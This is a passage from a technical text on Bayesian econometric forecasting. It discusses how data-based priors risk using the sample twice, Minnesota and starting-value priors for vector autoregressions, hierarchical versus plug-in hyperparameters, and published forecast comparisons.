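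In simulations with known measurement noise and 100 or more units, the coverage of the robust intervals that use both limits never fell below 92.9%, while that of the normal-prior intervals fell to 79%. The method treats its estimate of τ² as the known value, so it omits the uncertainty about τ² that a hierarchical forecaster would add. A floor of 2/k on the estimate, which is 0.2 for ten regions, at least prevents zero-width intervals.

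The forecast of the next measurement needs hardly any of this protection. The same construction, again with τ² = 0.5, widens its interval only from ±2.26 to ±2.29.

A forecaster can also put a distribution on the shape and average over it, instead of preparing for the worst shape. Ignatiadis and Kankanala generate each shape by drawing random points and weights from a Dirichlet process, then blurring the points with normal noise whose variance is also random. A small variance allows distributions made of nearly separate points, and a larger one allows smooth curves. Averaging over these shapes includes uncertainty about both the spread and the shape, although with few units the result will again depend on the hyperprior.

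### Setting the prior on separate data

A forecaster who sets the prior on one dataset and fits the model to another uses no observation twice. Litterman (1980) did this for VARs by choosing the prior tightness that forecast best over an early stretch of data, called a training sample or pre-sample. The prior can also come from other countries' data or from the settings used in published studies.

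Estimating τ² from a separate study removes the double counting but not the plug-in's overconfidence. Suppose an earlier study measured ten other regions, and the squares of its measurements also sum to 15. That study alone gives an estimate of 0.5 for τ², and the plug-in standard deviation for region 1's true deviation is again 0.58. A hierarchical forecaster who uses both sets of regions, with B uniform, gets a standard deviation of 0.75. It is therefore better to multiply the earlier study's marginal likelihood into the hyperprior, which keeps the uncertainty about τ².

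Splitting one sample also discards information. If a forecaster has 160 quarters and reserves 40 for the prior, the standard errors of flat-prior estimates from the remaining 120 rise by about 15%. The training sample may also be too short to be much use. With seven series and four lags, 40 quarters leave 36 usable observations to estimate the 29 coefficients in each equation. That might be enough to choose one measure of tightness, but hardly enough to set a prior for every coefficient.

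Giannone and colleagues add that the method leaves too many choices open. The forecaster has to decide how long the training sample should be, which forecast horizon to score, and whether to count errors in every series or only the important ones. When they tried Litterman's approach, they scored forecasts over the five years before each forecast date. Those years were also in the sample used to estimate the coefficients, so the two samples were not fully separate.

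Separate data may also come from a different population. Suppose another country has 100 regions whose squares sum to 500, which suggests a τ² of 4. A forecaster who pools them equally with the home data would estimate τ² at about 3.7, because there are only ten home regions. Yet if τ² were 4 at home, the home squares would sum to 15 or less only about 2% of the time, which is a good reason to give the foreign data less weight. Counting each foreign region as a twentieth of a home region lowers the estimate to 1.7 and the forecast for region 1 to 1.9. The weight is a judgement, and a single other country provides little evidence for choosing it.

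A forecaster who takes hyperparameter values from an earlier study may use the same data twice without realizing it. Many VAR forecasters copy the values that Sims and Zha recommended in 1998, and Giannone and colleagues centre their hyperpriors on them. Sims and Zha told Giannone and colleagues privately that the values came from roughly maximizing the marginal likelihood, so anyone who applies them to postwar US data is probably reusing some of the same quarters. The overlap does little harm in Giannone and colleagues' study because their hyperpriors are wide, but it would matter more for a forecaster who fixed the values.

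### Discounting the likelihood

Another remedy is to keep a prior that uses the sample and reduce the weight of the likelihood to compensate. Martin and Tang (2020) do this in *Empirical priors for prediction in sparse high-dimensional linear regression*, for regressions with more candidate predictors than observations, where most of the predictors have no effect. For each set of predictors, they centre a normal prior on the least-squares estimates and raise the likelihood to a power α just below 1.

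Take n measurements of one region, with noise variance 1 and average ȳ. Martin and Tang's prior becomes N(ȳ, 1/(γn)), where γ is now a number that sets its width. Apart from the factor −½, the exponent of the posterior is

αn(θ − ȳ)² + γn(θ − ȳ)² = (α + γ)n(θ − ȳ)²

so the posterior is N(ȳ, 1/((α + γ)n)). A flat prior and an ordinary likelihood would give a variance of 1/n. The discount offsets the reuse exactly when α = 1 − γ.

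| γ | α | Posterior variance × n | Coverage of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 95% |
| 0.005 | 0.99 | 1.005 | 95% |

The first row is equivalent to using the whole sample twice. The last row uses Martin and Tang's default settings, which make the posterior very slightly wider than a flat prior would. Their coverage theorem requires α + γ to be at most 1 for this reason.

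Adding a prior and then cancelling it makes it possible to compare sets of predictors, which a flat prior can't do because it makes marginal likelihoods meaningless. With the default settings, each extra predictor lowers a set's posterior weight by a factor of about 14 before any improvement in fit is counted, and a separate prior on the number of predictors adds a further penalty. Martin and Tang also want the speed of normal priors. A normal prior centred at zero shrinks large coefficients too much, and the usual alternatives with heavier tails are slow to compute. The tails hardly matter if the prior's centre is already close to the right value.

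The coverage guarantee assumes that the posterior probability of the correct set of predictors approaches 1, which generally requires every real effect to be large enough to detect. In one simulation, with 100 observations and 250 candidate predictors, the predictive distribution closely matched the one obtained by knowing in advance which five predictors mattered. That was an easy test, because the five coefficients were dozens of standard errors from zero.

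Discounting the likelihood corrects only the spread of the posterior. Suppose the prior comes from an earlier study that used 40 of the forecaster's 100 quarters. Raising the likelihood to the power 0.6 restores the right variance for a simple mean, but each old quarter then has a weight of 1.6 and each new one only 0.6. Dropping the old quarters from the likelihood gives every quarter a weight of 1. A discount is more useful when the forecaster knows roughly how much information the prior took from the sample but can't separate out the observations it used.

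### Checking forecasts against outcomes

Forecasters can test any remedy on past data, but each forecast must use only the information available at the time. Giannone and colleagues start with data for 1959 to 1974 and forecast one quarter and one year ahead. They then add a quarter of data, re-estimate everything, including the posterior for the hyperparameters, and repeat this to the end of 2008. This gives 137 predictive distributions at each horizon. Estimating the hyperparameters once from the full sample would let later outcomes influence earlier forecasts.

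The simplest check is to count how many outcomes fall inside the 95% intervals. With 137 independent forecasts, the standard error of the measured coverage is about 1.9 percentage points. It takes about a thousand independent forecasts to distinguish a true coverage of 93% from 95% with reasonable reliability. Year-ahead forecasts made every quarter overlap, so their errors are correlated and they contain less information than the same number of independent forecasts.

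A probability integral transform uses more of the distribution. It is the predictive probability of a value below the outcome, or, for simulated forecasts, the share of draws below the outcome. These values spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the forecasts are right, but too many fall near 0 or 1 if the intervals are too narrow. For a normal forecast with the right centre and a standard deviation 11% too small, like the plug-in forecast for region 1, about 25% of the values fall below 0.1 or above 0.9, instead of the expected 20%.

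The third check is the log score, the logarithm of the predictive density at the outcome. It rewards forecasts that are accurate and state their uncertainty correctly. If a normal forecast has the right centre, its expected score is 0.81 below the best possible when its standard deviation is half the right size, but only 0.32 below when it is double. Small errors in the standard deviation are hard to detect. One that is 11% too small lowers the expected score by about 0.015 per forecast, or 2 over 137 quarters, and chance alone moves that total by about as much.

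These checks can detect overconfidence but not identify its cause. The intervals could be too narrow because the forecaster fixed τ², the prior had the wrong shape, or the economy changed. The checks also test only future observations, so they can miss overconfidence about true deviations.

A forecaster whose intervals are too narrow can widen them until they have the right coverage of past outcomes. Those outcomes are then part of the fit, so only later outcomes can test the wider intervals. The same applies to any setting adjusted after seeing the test results. Suppose twenty versions of a model all have a true coverage of 92%, with independent errors. Over 137 quarters, the version with the highest coverage will on average cover about 96% of outcomes, and a forecaster who reports only that version will seem slightly too cautious.

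## Tests in economic forecasting

Most tests of estimated and hierarchical priors on real economic data use VARs. A VAR's prior has more settings than the single τ² used for the ten regions, and over more than forty years forecasters have developed habits for choosing them.

### The Minnesota prior

Robert Litterman introduced the most popular prior for VARs in a 1979 working paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. The prior is based on the belief that each series is close to a random walk, so the best forecast of next quarter's value is this quarter's value, perhaps plus a steady drift. The coefficient on a series' own first lag therefore has prior mean 1, and all other lag coefficients have prior mean 0. Some forecasters replace the 1 with 0 for series that tend to return to a mean, as in *Bayesian inference, on-line forecasting and model choice for large VAR models* (2026).

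For lag s of series j in the equation for series i, the coefficient's prior standard deviation is

(λ/s) × (σᵢ/σⱼ)

where λ is the overall tightness and σᵢ is the typical size of a shock to series i. Dividing by s pulls distant lags harder towards zero, because recent values are usually more informative. The ratio σᵢ/σⱼ adjusts for units. Suppose that λ is 0.2 and that shocks to output are three times as large as shocks to the interest rate. In the output equation, the coefficient on output's own first lag then has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2. The coefficient on last quarter's interest rate has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.6, and on the rate four quarters ago, 0.15. As λ approaches zero, every series becomes a random walk, and as λ grows, the estimates approach least squares.

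Litterman's original version also shrank the coefficients on other series' lags more strongly than those on a series' own lags. Many later forecasters dropped this feature because without it the posterior has a closed form and is quick to simulate.

### Two priors on the starting values

The Minnesota prior does little to stop a VAR from attributing too much of a series' history to a smooth path from its starting values. To prevent this, forecasters use two more priors, both implemented as artificial observations added to the real data.

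The first is the sum-of-coefficients prior, which Doan, Litterman and Sims proposed in 1984. It adds one artificial observation for each series, in which the series has stood at ȳ, the average of its first p observations, and stays there. If b₁ to b_p are the coefficients on the series' own lags, u is a shock with standard deviation σ, and κ is the prior's tightness setting, the observation is

ȳ/κ = (b₁ + … + b_p) ȳ/κ + u

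Solving for the sum gives

b₁ + … + b_p = 1 − κu/ȳ

so the sum has prior mean 1 and standard deviation κσ/ȳ. For an interest rate that starts at 5%, with shocks of one percentage point and κ = 1, that is 0.2. As κ approaches zero, every series gets its own unit root. This rules out cointegration, in which series wander individually but some combination of them, such as the gap between two interest rates, keeps returning to a stable level.

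Christopher Sims added the second prior in 1993 to allow for cointegration. It uses a single artificial observation in which all the series equal their starting averages, and it includes the constants. When this prior is very tight, either the series have those averages as their long-run means or some of them have unit roots without drift. In both cases the model forecasts no change from the starting averages, so the smooth path disappears.

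Both priors depend on the first p observations. The usual VAR likelihood takes those observations as given and assigns them no density, so their information about the starting level enters only through the prior and isn't counted twice.

In *Bayesian VARs*, Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2012) forecast 18 monthly US series. With the two priors, a model in levels was about as accurate as a model in growth rates. Without them, the levels model's root mean squared errors were about 11% higher than the growth-rate model's.

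### Where the sample enters

Forecasters rarely know the shock sizes σᵢ, so they fit a separate autoregression to each series and use the standard deviation of its residuals. Litterman did this in 1986 and Sims and Zha did it in 1998, and *Bayesian inference, on-line forecasting and model choice for large VAR models* still describes it as standard. The same observations are therefore used twice, to set the scale of the prior and to compute the likelihood.

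This reuse is nearly harmless. With 160 quarters, a residual standard deviation has a sampling error of about 6%, and the ratio of two independent ones about 8%. Sampling error could easily have made the prior standard deviation in the example above 0.55 or 0.65 instead of 0.6, but that would hardly change a forecast.

The choice of λ has more influence. Forecasters can choose it using a pre-sample, the marginal likelihood or a target fit. Bańbura, Giannone and Reichlin (2010) chose the λ that made a large VAR fit the sample as closely as a small VAR with a flat prior, so that adding series could not produce a spuriously close fit. Forecasters who copy Sims and Zha's settings use λ = 0.2.

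### Fit and penalty in the marginal likelihood

Giannone and colleagues show how the marginal likelihood of a VAR balances fit against imprecision. For a single series with T observations and p lags, their formula is

p(y | γ) ∝ (V_prior/V_post)^((T − p + d)/2) × ∏ (Vₜ)^(−1/2)

where V_prior and V_post are the prior and posterior means of the shock variance, d is a fixed number from the prior on that variance, and Vₜ is the variance of the one-step forecast of observation t from the observations before it. With several series, determinants of matrices replace the variances.

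The first factor rewards fit, because small residuals make V_post small. V_post also increases with the distance between the estimated coefficients and their prior means, relative to the prior's width, so a tight prior in the wrong place lowers this factor. The second factor penalizes imprecise forecasts. The forecast variance is

Vₜ = V_prior × (1 + xₜ′(X′X + Ω⁻¹)⁻¹xₜ)

where xₜ holds the lagged values, X the lagged values for earlier periods, and Ω the prior variances of the coefficients relative to the shock variance. Loosening the prior raises Ω, which raises every Vₜ.

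Before any data arrive, X is empty and the bracket is 1 + xₜ′Ωxₜ. Take three series with five lags and λ = 0.2, and suppose that every lagged value is five times the size of a typical shock. Ignoring the constant, the sum xₜ′Ωxₜ is

0.2² × 25 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + 1/25) × 3 = 4.4

so the variance of the first forecast is 5.4 times the shock variance. With 22 series it would be 33 times. To bring it back to 5.4, λ would have to fall to about 0.07. Giannone and colleagues find this pattern in US data, where the most probable value of λ falls as the model grows.

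The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, two common ways of penalizing complex models, cannot be used to choose λ. Their penalties depend on the number of parameters, which is the same for a VAR whatever its prior, so both criteria would always lead to the loosest prior.

### Learned shrinkage against flat priors

Giannone and colleagues ran the best-known test of a hierarchical prior in a VAR, a forecasting experiment using quarterly US data from 1959 to 2008. They built models of three sizes. The small one contains GDP, the GDP deflator (a price index) and the federal funds rate (the Federal Reserve's main policy rate). The medium one adds consumption, investment, hours worked and wages. The large one has 22 series, including employment, bond rates and share prices. All three have five lags and combine the Minnesota prior with both priors on the starting values.

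The point forecast is the median of the predictive distribution. The target is annualized growth over the next quarter or year, except for interest rates, where it is the average quarterly change. The table gives mean squared errors over the 137 recursive forecasts for 1975 to 2008. The random walk with drift is the forecast the Minnesota prior would produce if λ were zero.

| Forecast | Small, flat | Small, hierarchical | Medium, flat | Medium, hierarchical | Large, hierarchical | Random walk |
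|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, one quarter | 13.57 | 9.61 | 19.18 | 7.97 | 8.18 | 10.23 |
| Inflation, one quarter | 1.54 | 1.32 | 2.27 | 1.35 | 1.10 | 5.19 |
| Funds rate, one quarter | 1.61 | 1.04 | 1.83 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| GDP, one year | 5.39 | 3.85 | 11.90 | 3.42 | 3.97 | 3.98 |
| Inflation, one year | 1.61 | 1.45 | 2.22 | 1.58 | 0.96 | 4.65 |
| Funds rate, one year | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.31 |

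The hierarchical model beats the flat-prior model in every row of the table. For GDP one quarter ahead, it cuts the mean squared error by 29% in the small model and 58% in the medium one. Adding four series made the flat-prior forecasts of GDP much worse and the hierarchical ones better. In the medium model, each equation has 36 coefficients, and the first forecast is based on only 59 usable quarters. In the large model, each equation has 111 coefficients, so least squares has no unique solution for the early samples, and the table has no flat-prior column for that model.

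The hierarchical models have a smaller advantage over other simple methods. The random walk forecasts the funds rate about as well as they do. It forecasts inflation very badly, but only because it assumes that prices rise at a constant average rate. Predicting that next year's inflation will equal last year's gives a mean squared error of 1.24 at the one-year horizon, which is better than the small and medium hierarchical models and worse than the large one. A regression on three factors that summarize 149 series is about as accurate as the large VAR.

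Squared errors don't measure how accurately a model estimates the uncertainty of its forecasts, so Giannone and colleagues also compare log scores. The next table shows the hierarchical model's average gain in log score over the flat-prior model, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Forecast | Small model | Medium model |
|---|---|---|
| GDP, one quarter | 0.10 (0.04) | 0.31 (0.05) |
| Inflation, one quarter | 0.05 (0.03) | 0.15 (0.05) |
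| Funds rate, one quarter | 0.07 (0.07) | 0.10 (0.13) |
| GDP, one year | 0.11 (0.07) | 0.43 (0.12) |
| Inflation, one year | 0.05 (0.10) | 0.02 (0.22) |
| Funds rate, one year | 0.26 (0.07) | 0.27 (0.12) |

A gain of 0.31 means the hierarchical model typically gave the actual outcome a density about 36% higher. All twelve gains are positive, but only six exceed two standard errors, and Giannone and colleagues call the standard errors a rough guide. The gains over the random walk are clear for inflation and, in the two larger models, for GDP one quarter ahead. Elsewhere they are close to zero.

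They also ran a simulation, which tested estimated responses to a policy shock rather than forecasts. They generated 500 artificial datasets of 200 quarters from an economic model, so they knew the true responses. At some horizons, the hierarchical VAR estimated the responses of output, consumption and investment about twice as accurately as the flat-prior VAR. The exception was the interest rate, whose response the hierarchical VAR made too persistent because of the sum-of-coefficients prior, according to their analysis. Estimating how tight the prior should be did not fully remove the bias it introduced.

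### Learned settings against fixed ones

The hierarchical model differs from the flat-prior model in several ways, any of which could produce the gains. It uses three informative priors, estimates their tightness from the sample, and averages over the remaining uncertainty about that tightness.

Giannone and colleagues partly separate them by trying other ways of setting the same priors. With the fixed values that Sims and Zha recommended, mean squared errors were at most 20% higher than with the hierarchical method in the small and medium models, and about the same in the large one. For GDP one quarter ahead in the medium model, the error with fixed values was therefore at most 9.6, compared with 19.18 under the flat prior and 7.97 under the hierarchical one. The fixed values thus achieve at least 85% of the hierarchical method's improvement over the flat prior in the medium model, and at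 least half of it in the small model.

The older data-based methods did worse than the fixed values. Choosing the settings by past forecast accuracy gave mean squared errors up to 40% higher than the hierarchical method's, and choosing them to match a target fit gave errors up to 65% higher. The increases were largest for inflation forecasts. Letting the sample set the prior is evidently not an advantage in itself, though the fixed values had also been roughly tuned by marginal likelihood.

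Carriero and colleagues compared the usual fixed value, λ = 0.2, with the value that maximizes the marginal likelihood. They chose from sixteen values between 0.01 and 5 and repeated the choice at every forecast date. Their US data run from 1973 to 2010, with forecasts from 1986 onwards at horizons of one to twelve months. The marginal likelihood was highest at 0.15 every time. Using 0.15 instead of 0.2 lowered the root mean squared error by 1.4% on average and raised the log score by about 0.005 per forecast.

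These gains are tiny because 0.15 is close to the conventional 0.2, so the study mostly confirms that 0.2 suits this kind of data. In a smaller model with seven series, the value chosen by marginal likelihood was 0.2 itself. Results for Canada, France and the UK were similar, with median reductions in error of 1.2% for Canada and 0.8% for the UK. In the US data, choosing the number of lags by marginal likelihood helped slightly more, with a median reduction of about 3%.

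Other modelling choices affected the density forecasts far more. Estimating the model on only the latest eleven years, instead of all past data, raised log scores by 0.05 to 0.11 for Canada, France and the UK. Carriero and colleagues suspect that the size of economic shocks changes over time, which their model ignores. A forecaster with limited time should probably deal with changing volatility before refining λ.

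### Plug-in against full averaging

None of these results shows whether averaging over λ gives better forecasts than fixing it at its estimate. Giannone and colleagues average over λ, while Carriero and colleagues fix it, and neither study compares the two methods on the same data. Carriero and colleagues also do not report interval coverage. The estimate of λ was 0.15 at every date, but this does not prove that the marginal likelihood had a sharp peak, because successive samples share most of their observations and would tend to give similar estimates anyway.

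Carriero and colleagues compare forecasts that average over simulated coefficients with forecasts that use only the coefficients' posterior means. The two had nearly identical point accuracy, with root mean squared errors that never differed by as much as 1% in the data for Canada, France and the UK. One month ahead, the forecast is linear in the coefficients, so the two versions agree exactly apart from simulation error. Forecasts at longer horizons involve powers of the coefficients, but the difference stays small. For example, if an autoregressive coefficient has mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.05, its expected square is 0.8125, while the square of its mean is 0.81. The accuracy of point forecasts is therefore a poor measure of the harm done by ignoring uncertainty.

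Another of their tests seems to show that fixing a quantity at an estimate makes forecasts much less accurate. Litterman avoided simulation by estimating the shock variances beforehand, holding them fixed and assuming that shocks to different series are uncorrelated. In a version that shrinks all lags equally, this approach raised root mean squared errors by 10.6% and lowered log scores by 0.25. Carriero and colleagues blame the assumption of uncorrelated shocks. But when all lags shrink equally, the shock variances cancel out of the formula for the coefficients' posterior means, so this assumption should leave one-month point forecasts unchanged and later ones almost unchanged. Something else must have differed between the models. A likely candidate is the pair of priors on the starting values. Litterman's original version lacked them, and removing them in the earlier test reduced accuracy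 by about the same amount. The drop of 0.25 is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much fixing the variances lowers log scores.

Katz and Weiss (2025), in *Bayesian Shrinkage in High-Dimensional VAR Models*, do report coverage, though for coefficients and not forecasts. In one of their simulations, three series depend only on their previous values, but the forecaster fits four lags to 180 observations. They repeated this 50 times with several methods, including these three:

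| Method | Coverage of 95% coefficient intervals | Forecast error (root mean squared) |
|---|---|---|
| Horseshoe prior, averaged over its scales | 97.2% | 0.211 |
| Normal prior with fixed variance 1 | about 94–95% | 0.215 |
| James–Stein-type shrinkage, estimated from the data | 85.7% | 0.213 |

The horseshoe is a hierarchical prior that shrinks small coefficients strongly and large ones very little. The James–Stein-type method sets its shrinkage with an empirical Bayes formula and gets its intervals by refitting the model to resampled blocks of data. Its forecasts were as good as the others', but its intervals missed the true coefficient about three times as often as they should have.

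The gap between 97.2% and 85.7% does not isolate the effect of plugging in, because the methods differ in several other ways. Katz and Weiss centred the James–Stein-type intervals on estimates that shrinkage had biased towards zero, and they based the standard errors on only 30 resamples. Each refit also re-estimated the amount of shrinkage, so these intervals already include some uncertainty about it. Intervals from the fixed normal prior covered well without averaging over hyperparameters. The true coefficients in this simulation were never far outside −1 to 1, so a prior variance of 1 shrank their estimates very little. A clean test would keep the prior's shape, the data and the lags the same, and change only the treatment of λ.

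Such a test would now be easy to run. The R package in *Bayesian Analyses of Structural Vector Autoregressions with Sign, Zero, and Narrative Restrictions* (2025) draws the settings of Giannone and colleagues' priors from their posterior with a single command. A forecaster could run it once with the draws and once with λ fixed at its most probable value. But differences in the log score would probably be hard to detect, because even a standard deviation that is 11% too small lowers the score by only about 0.015 per forecast. Interval coverage for simulated coefficients would show the effect more clearly.

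### A flat ridge in the marginal likelihood

How much averaging could matter depends on how well the sample identifies the tightness. Unlike most studies, *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (Kitagawa and Martinalli, 2026) publishes the marginal likelihood for a range of settings. The paper is about how a central bank should choose a path for its interest rate, and it uses a VAR with four lags estimated on 144 quarters of US data from 1970 to 2005. One version has five series: the output gap, inflation, commodity prices, the federal funds rate and a measure of unexpected policy changes.

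Their prior has an overall tightness λ₁ and a second setting λ₂, which multiplies the prior standard deviation for lags of other series. They chose both by maximizing the marginal likelihood over a grid. For each λ₁, the table gives the best λ₂ and the marginal likelihood relative to its peak.

| λ₁ | Best λ₂ | λ₁ × λ₂ | Relative to peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1 |
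| 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.0001 |

The second and third rows have the same marginal likelihood to the last digit reported. Kitagawa and Martinalli use the values in the second row, but the marginal likelihoods are simulation estimates, and a slightly different run could have favoured the third. Values of λ₁ from 0.15 to 0.30 all have a marginal likelihood within a factor of ten of the peak, so the data barely distinguish between priors whose variances for a series' own lags differ by a factor of four. If every pair on the grid were equally probable in advance, the chosen pair would have at most 40% of the posterior probability, whereas a plug-in forecaster gives it 100%.

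The data are much more informative about the product λ₁ × λ₂, which sets the shrinkage for other series' lags and stays between 0.10 and 0.20 in every row. With λ₂ held at 1, raising λ₁ to 0.4 takes the product outside this range and lowers the marginal likelihood by a factor of about a hundred million. One reason is probably that a typical equation has sixteen coefficients on other series' lags and only four on its own, so the sample contains more evidence about the first group.

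Even when the ridge is flat, uncertainty may be only slightly understated. Suppose that least squares puts a series' own first-lag coefficient at 0.7 with a standard error of 0.1, and that the prior mean is 0.9, as for inflation in this study. The posterior mean is 0.76 with λ₁ = 0.15 and 0.72 with λ₁ = 0.30. If the two values are equally plausible, averaging over them adds about 5% to the coefficient's variance, or 3% to its standard deviation. The effect on next quarter's forecast is smaller still. The prior's exact width matters little here because the sample estimates the coefficient precisely. For a coefficient with a standard error of 0.3, the same change in λ₁ would move the posterior mean from 0.86 to 0.80, and a few such coefficients could shift a long-range forecast noticeably.

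Kitagawa and Martinalli fix the tightness but average over the VAR's coefficients, and they show that this second step can matter a lot for decisions. Take a bank that expects inflation to be one point above target and can lower it by θ points for each point on the interest rate. The rise i that minimizes the expected value of (1 − θi)² is

i = E[θ]/E[θ²]

If θ has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, then E[θ²] is 0.5 and the best rise is 1 point. A bank that treats θ as known to be 0.5 would raise the rate by 2 points. In Kitagawa and Martinalli's simulations, the rule that averages over coefficients did better than the plug-in rule at no fewer than 95% of the parameter values. The plug-in rule's median excess loss was almost eight times the averaging rule's when policy worked through surprises, and three times when it worked through announcements. They drew the parameter values from their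 model's posterior, which favours the averaging rule because it is built for that posterior, but the gaps are large. A plug-in can therefore lead to poor decisions even when it does no visible harm to point forecasts.

The simulations also had to avoid using the prior twice, the counterpart of using the data twice. Their artificial estimates needed a realistic amount of sampling noise. The posterior from the main analysis already includes information from the prior, so taking the noise from it would have made the estimates too precise, and the Bayes rule would then have added the prior again. The simulations instead took the noise from a version of the model with a nearly flat prior.

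### Forecasting many short series

A panel follows many units, such as firms or regions, over a few periods each. Each series is too short to estimate its level well, but there are many units from which to learn the prior. A panel therefore resembles the regional example more closely than a VAR does.

Liu, Moon and Schorfheide (2020) developed an empirical Bayes method for panels. It uses Tweedie's formula, which gives a posterior mean without an explicit estimate of the prior. Let a measurement y be a true level θ plus normal noise of variance 1, and let p(y) be the density of measurements across units. Since the slope of the normal density at y − θ is (θ − y) times its height, differentiating p(y) and dividing by p(y) gives

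p′(y)/p(y) = E[θ | y] − y

and therefore

E[θ | y] = y + d log p(y)/dy

The forecaster estimates the density of the observed measurements and computes the slope of its logarithm. In the regional model, the measurements have variance 1/B, the slope is −By, and the formula gives the familiar (1 − B)y. Ignatiadis and Kankanala report that the method's regret approaches zero as the number of units grows. Regret is the extra expected error compared with that of a forecaster who knows the true distribution of the levels.

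Tweedie's formula supplies only a point forecast. Differentiating once more gives the posterior variance,

Var(θ | y) = 1 + d² log p(y)/dy²

but this depends on the curvature of an estimated density, which is harder to estimate than its slope. An interval again requires an estimate of the prior itself, which the calculation then treats as exact.

The same economists later preferred a fully Bayesian approach for interval and density forecasts. The reason Ignatiadis and Kankanala quote is an argument from principle, not a measured difference in coverage, but it comes from researchers who had developed the alternative themselves.

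Software for panel VARs is also moving towards averaging. The package in *Forecasting with Bayesian Panel Vector Autoregressions Using the R Package bpvars* (2026) starts from a Minnesota-type prior but multiplies its centre by an unknown number, m. The prior is centred on a random walk when m = 1 and on zero for every lag coefficient when m = 0. The package gives m a normal hyperprior with mean 1 and variance 1, so the sample can move the centre, and the forecasts include the uncertainty about it. The hyperprior's mean and variance are fixed in advance at values meant to carry little information.
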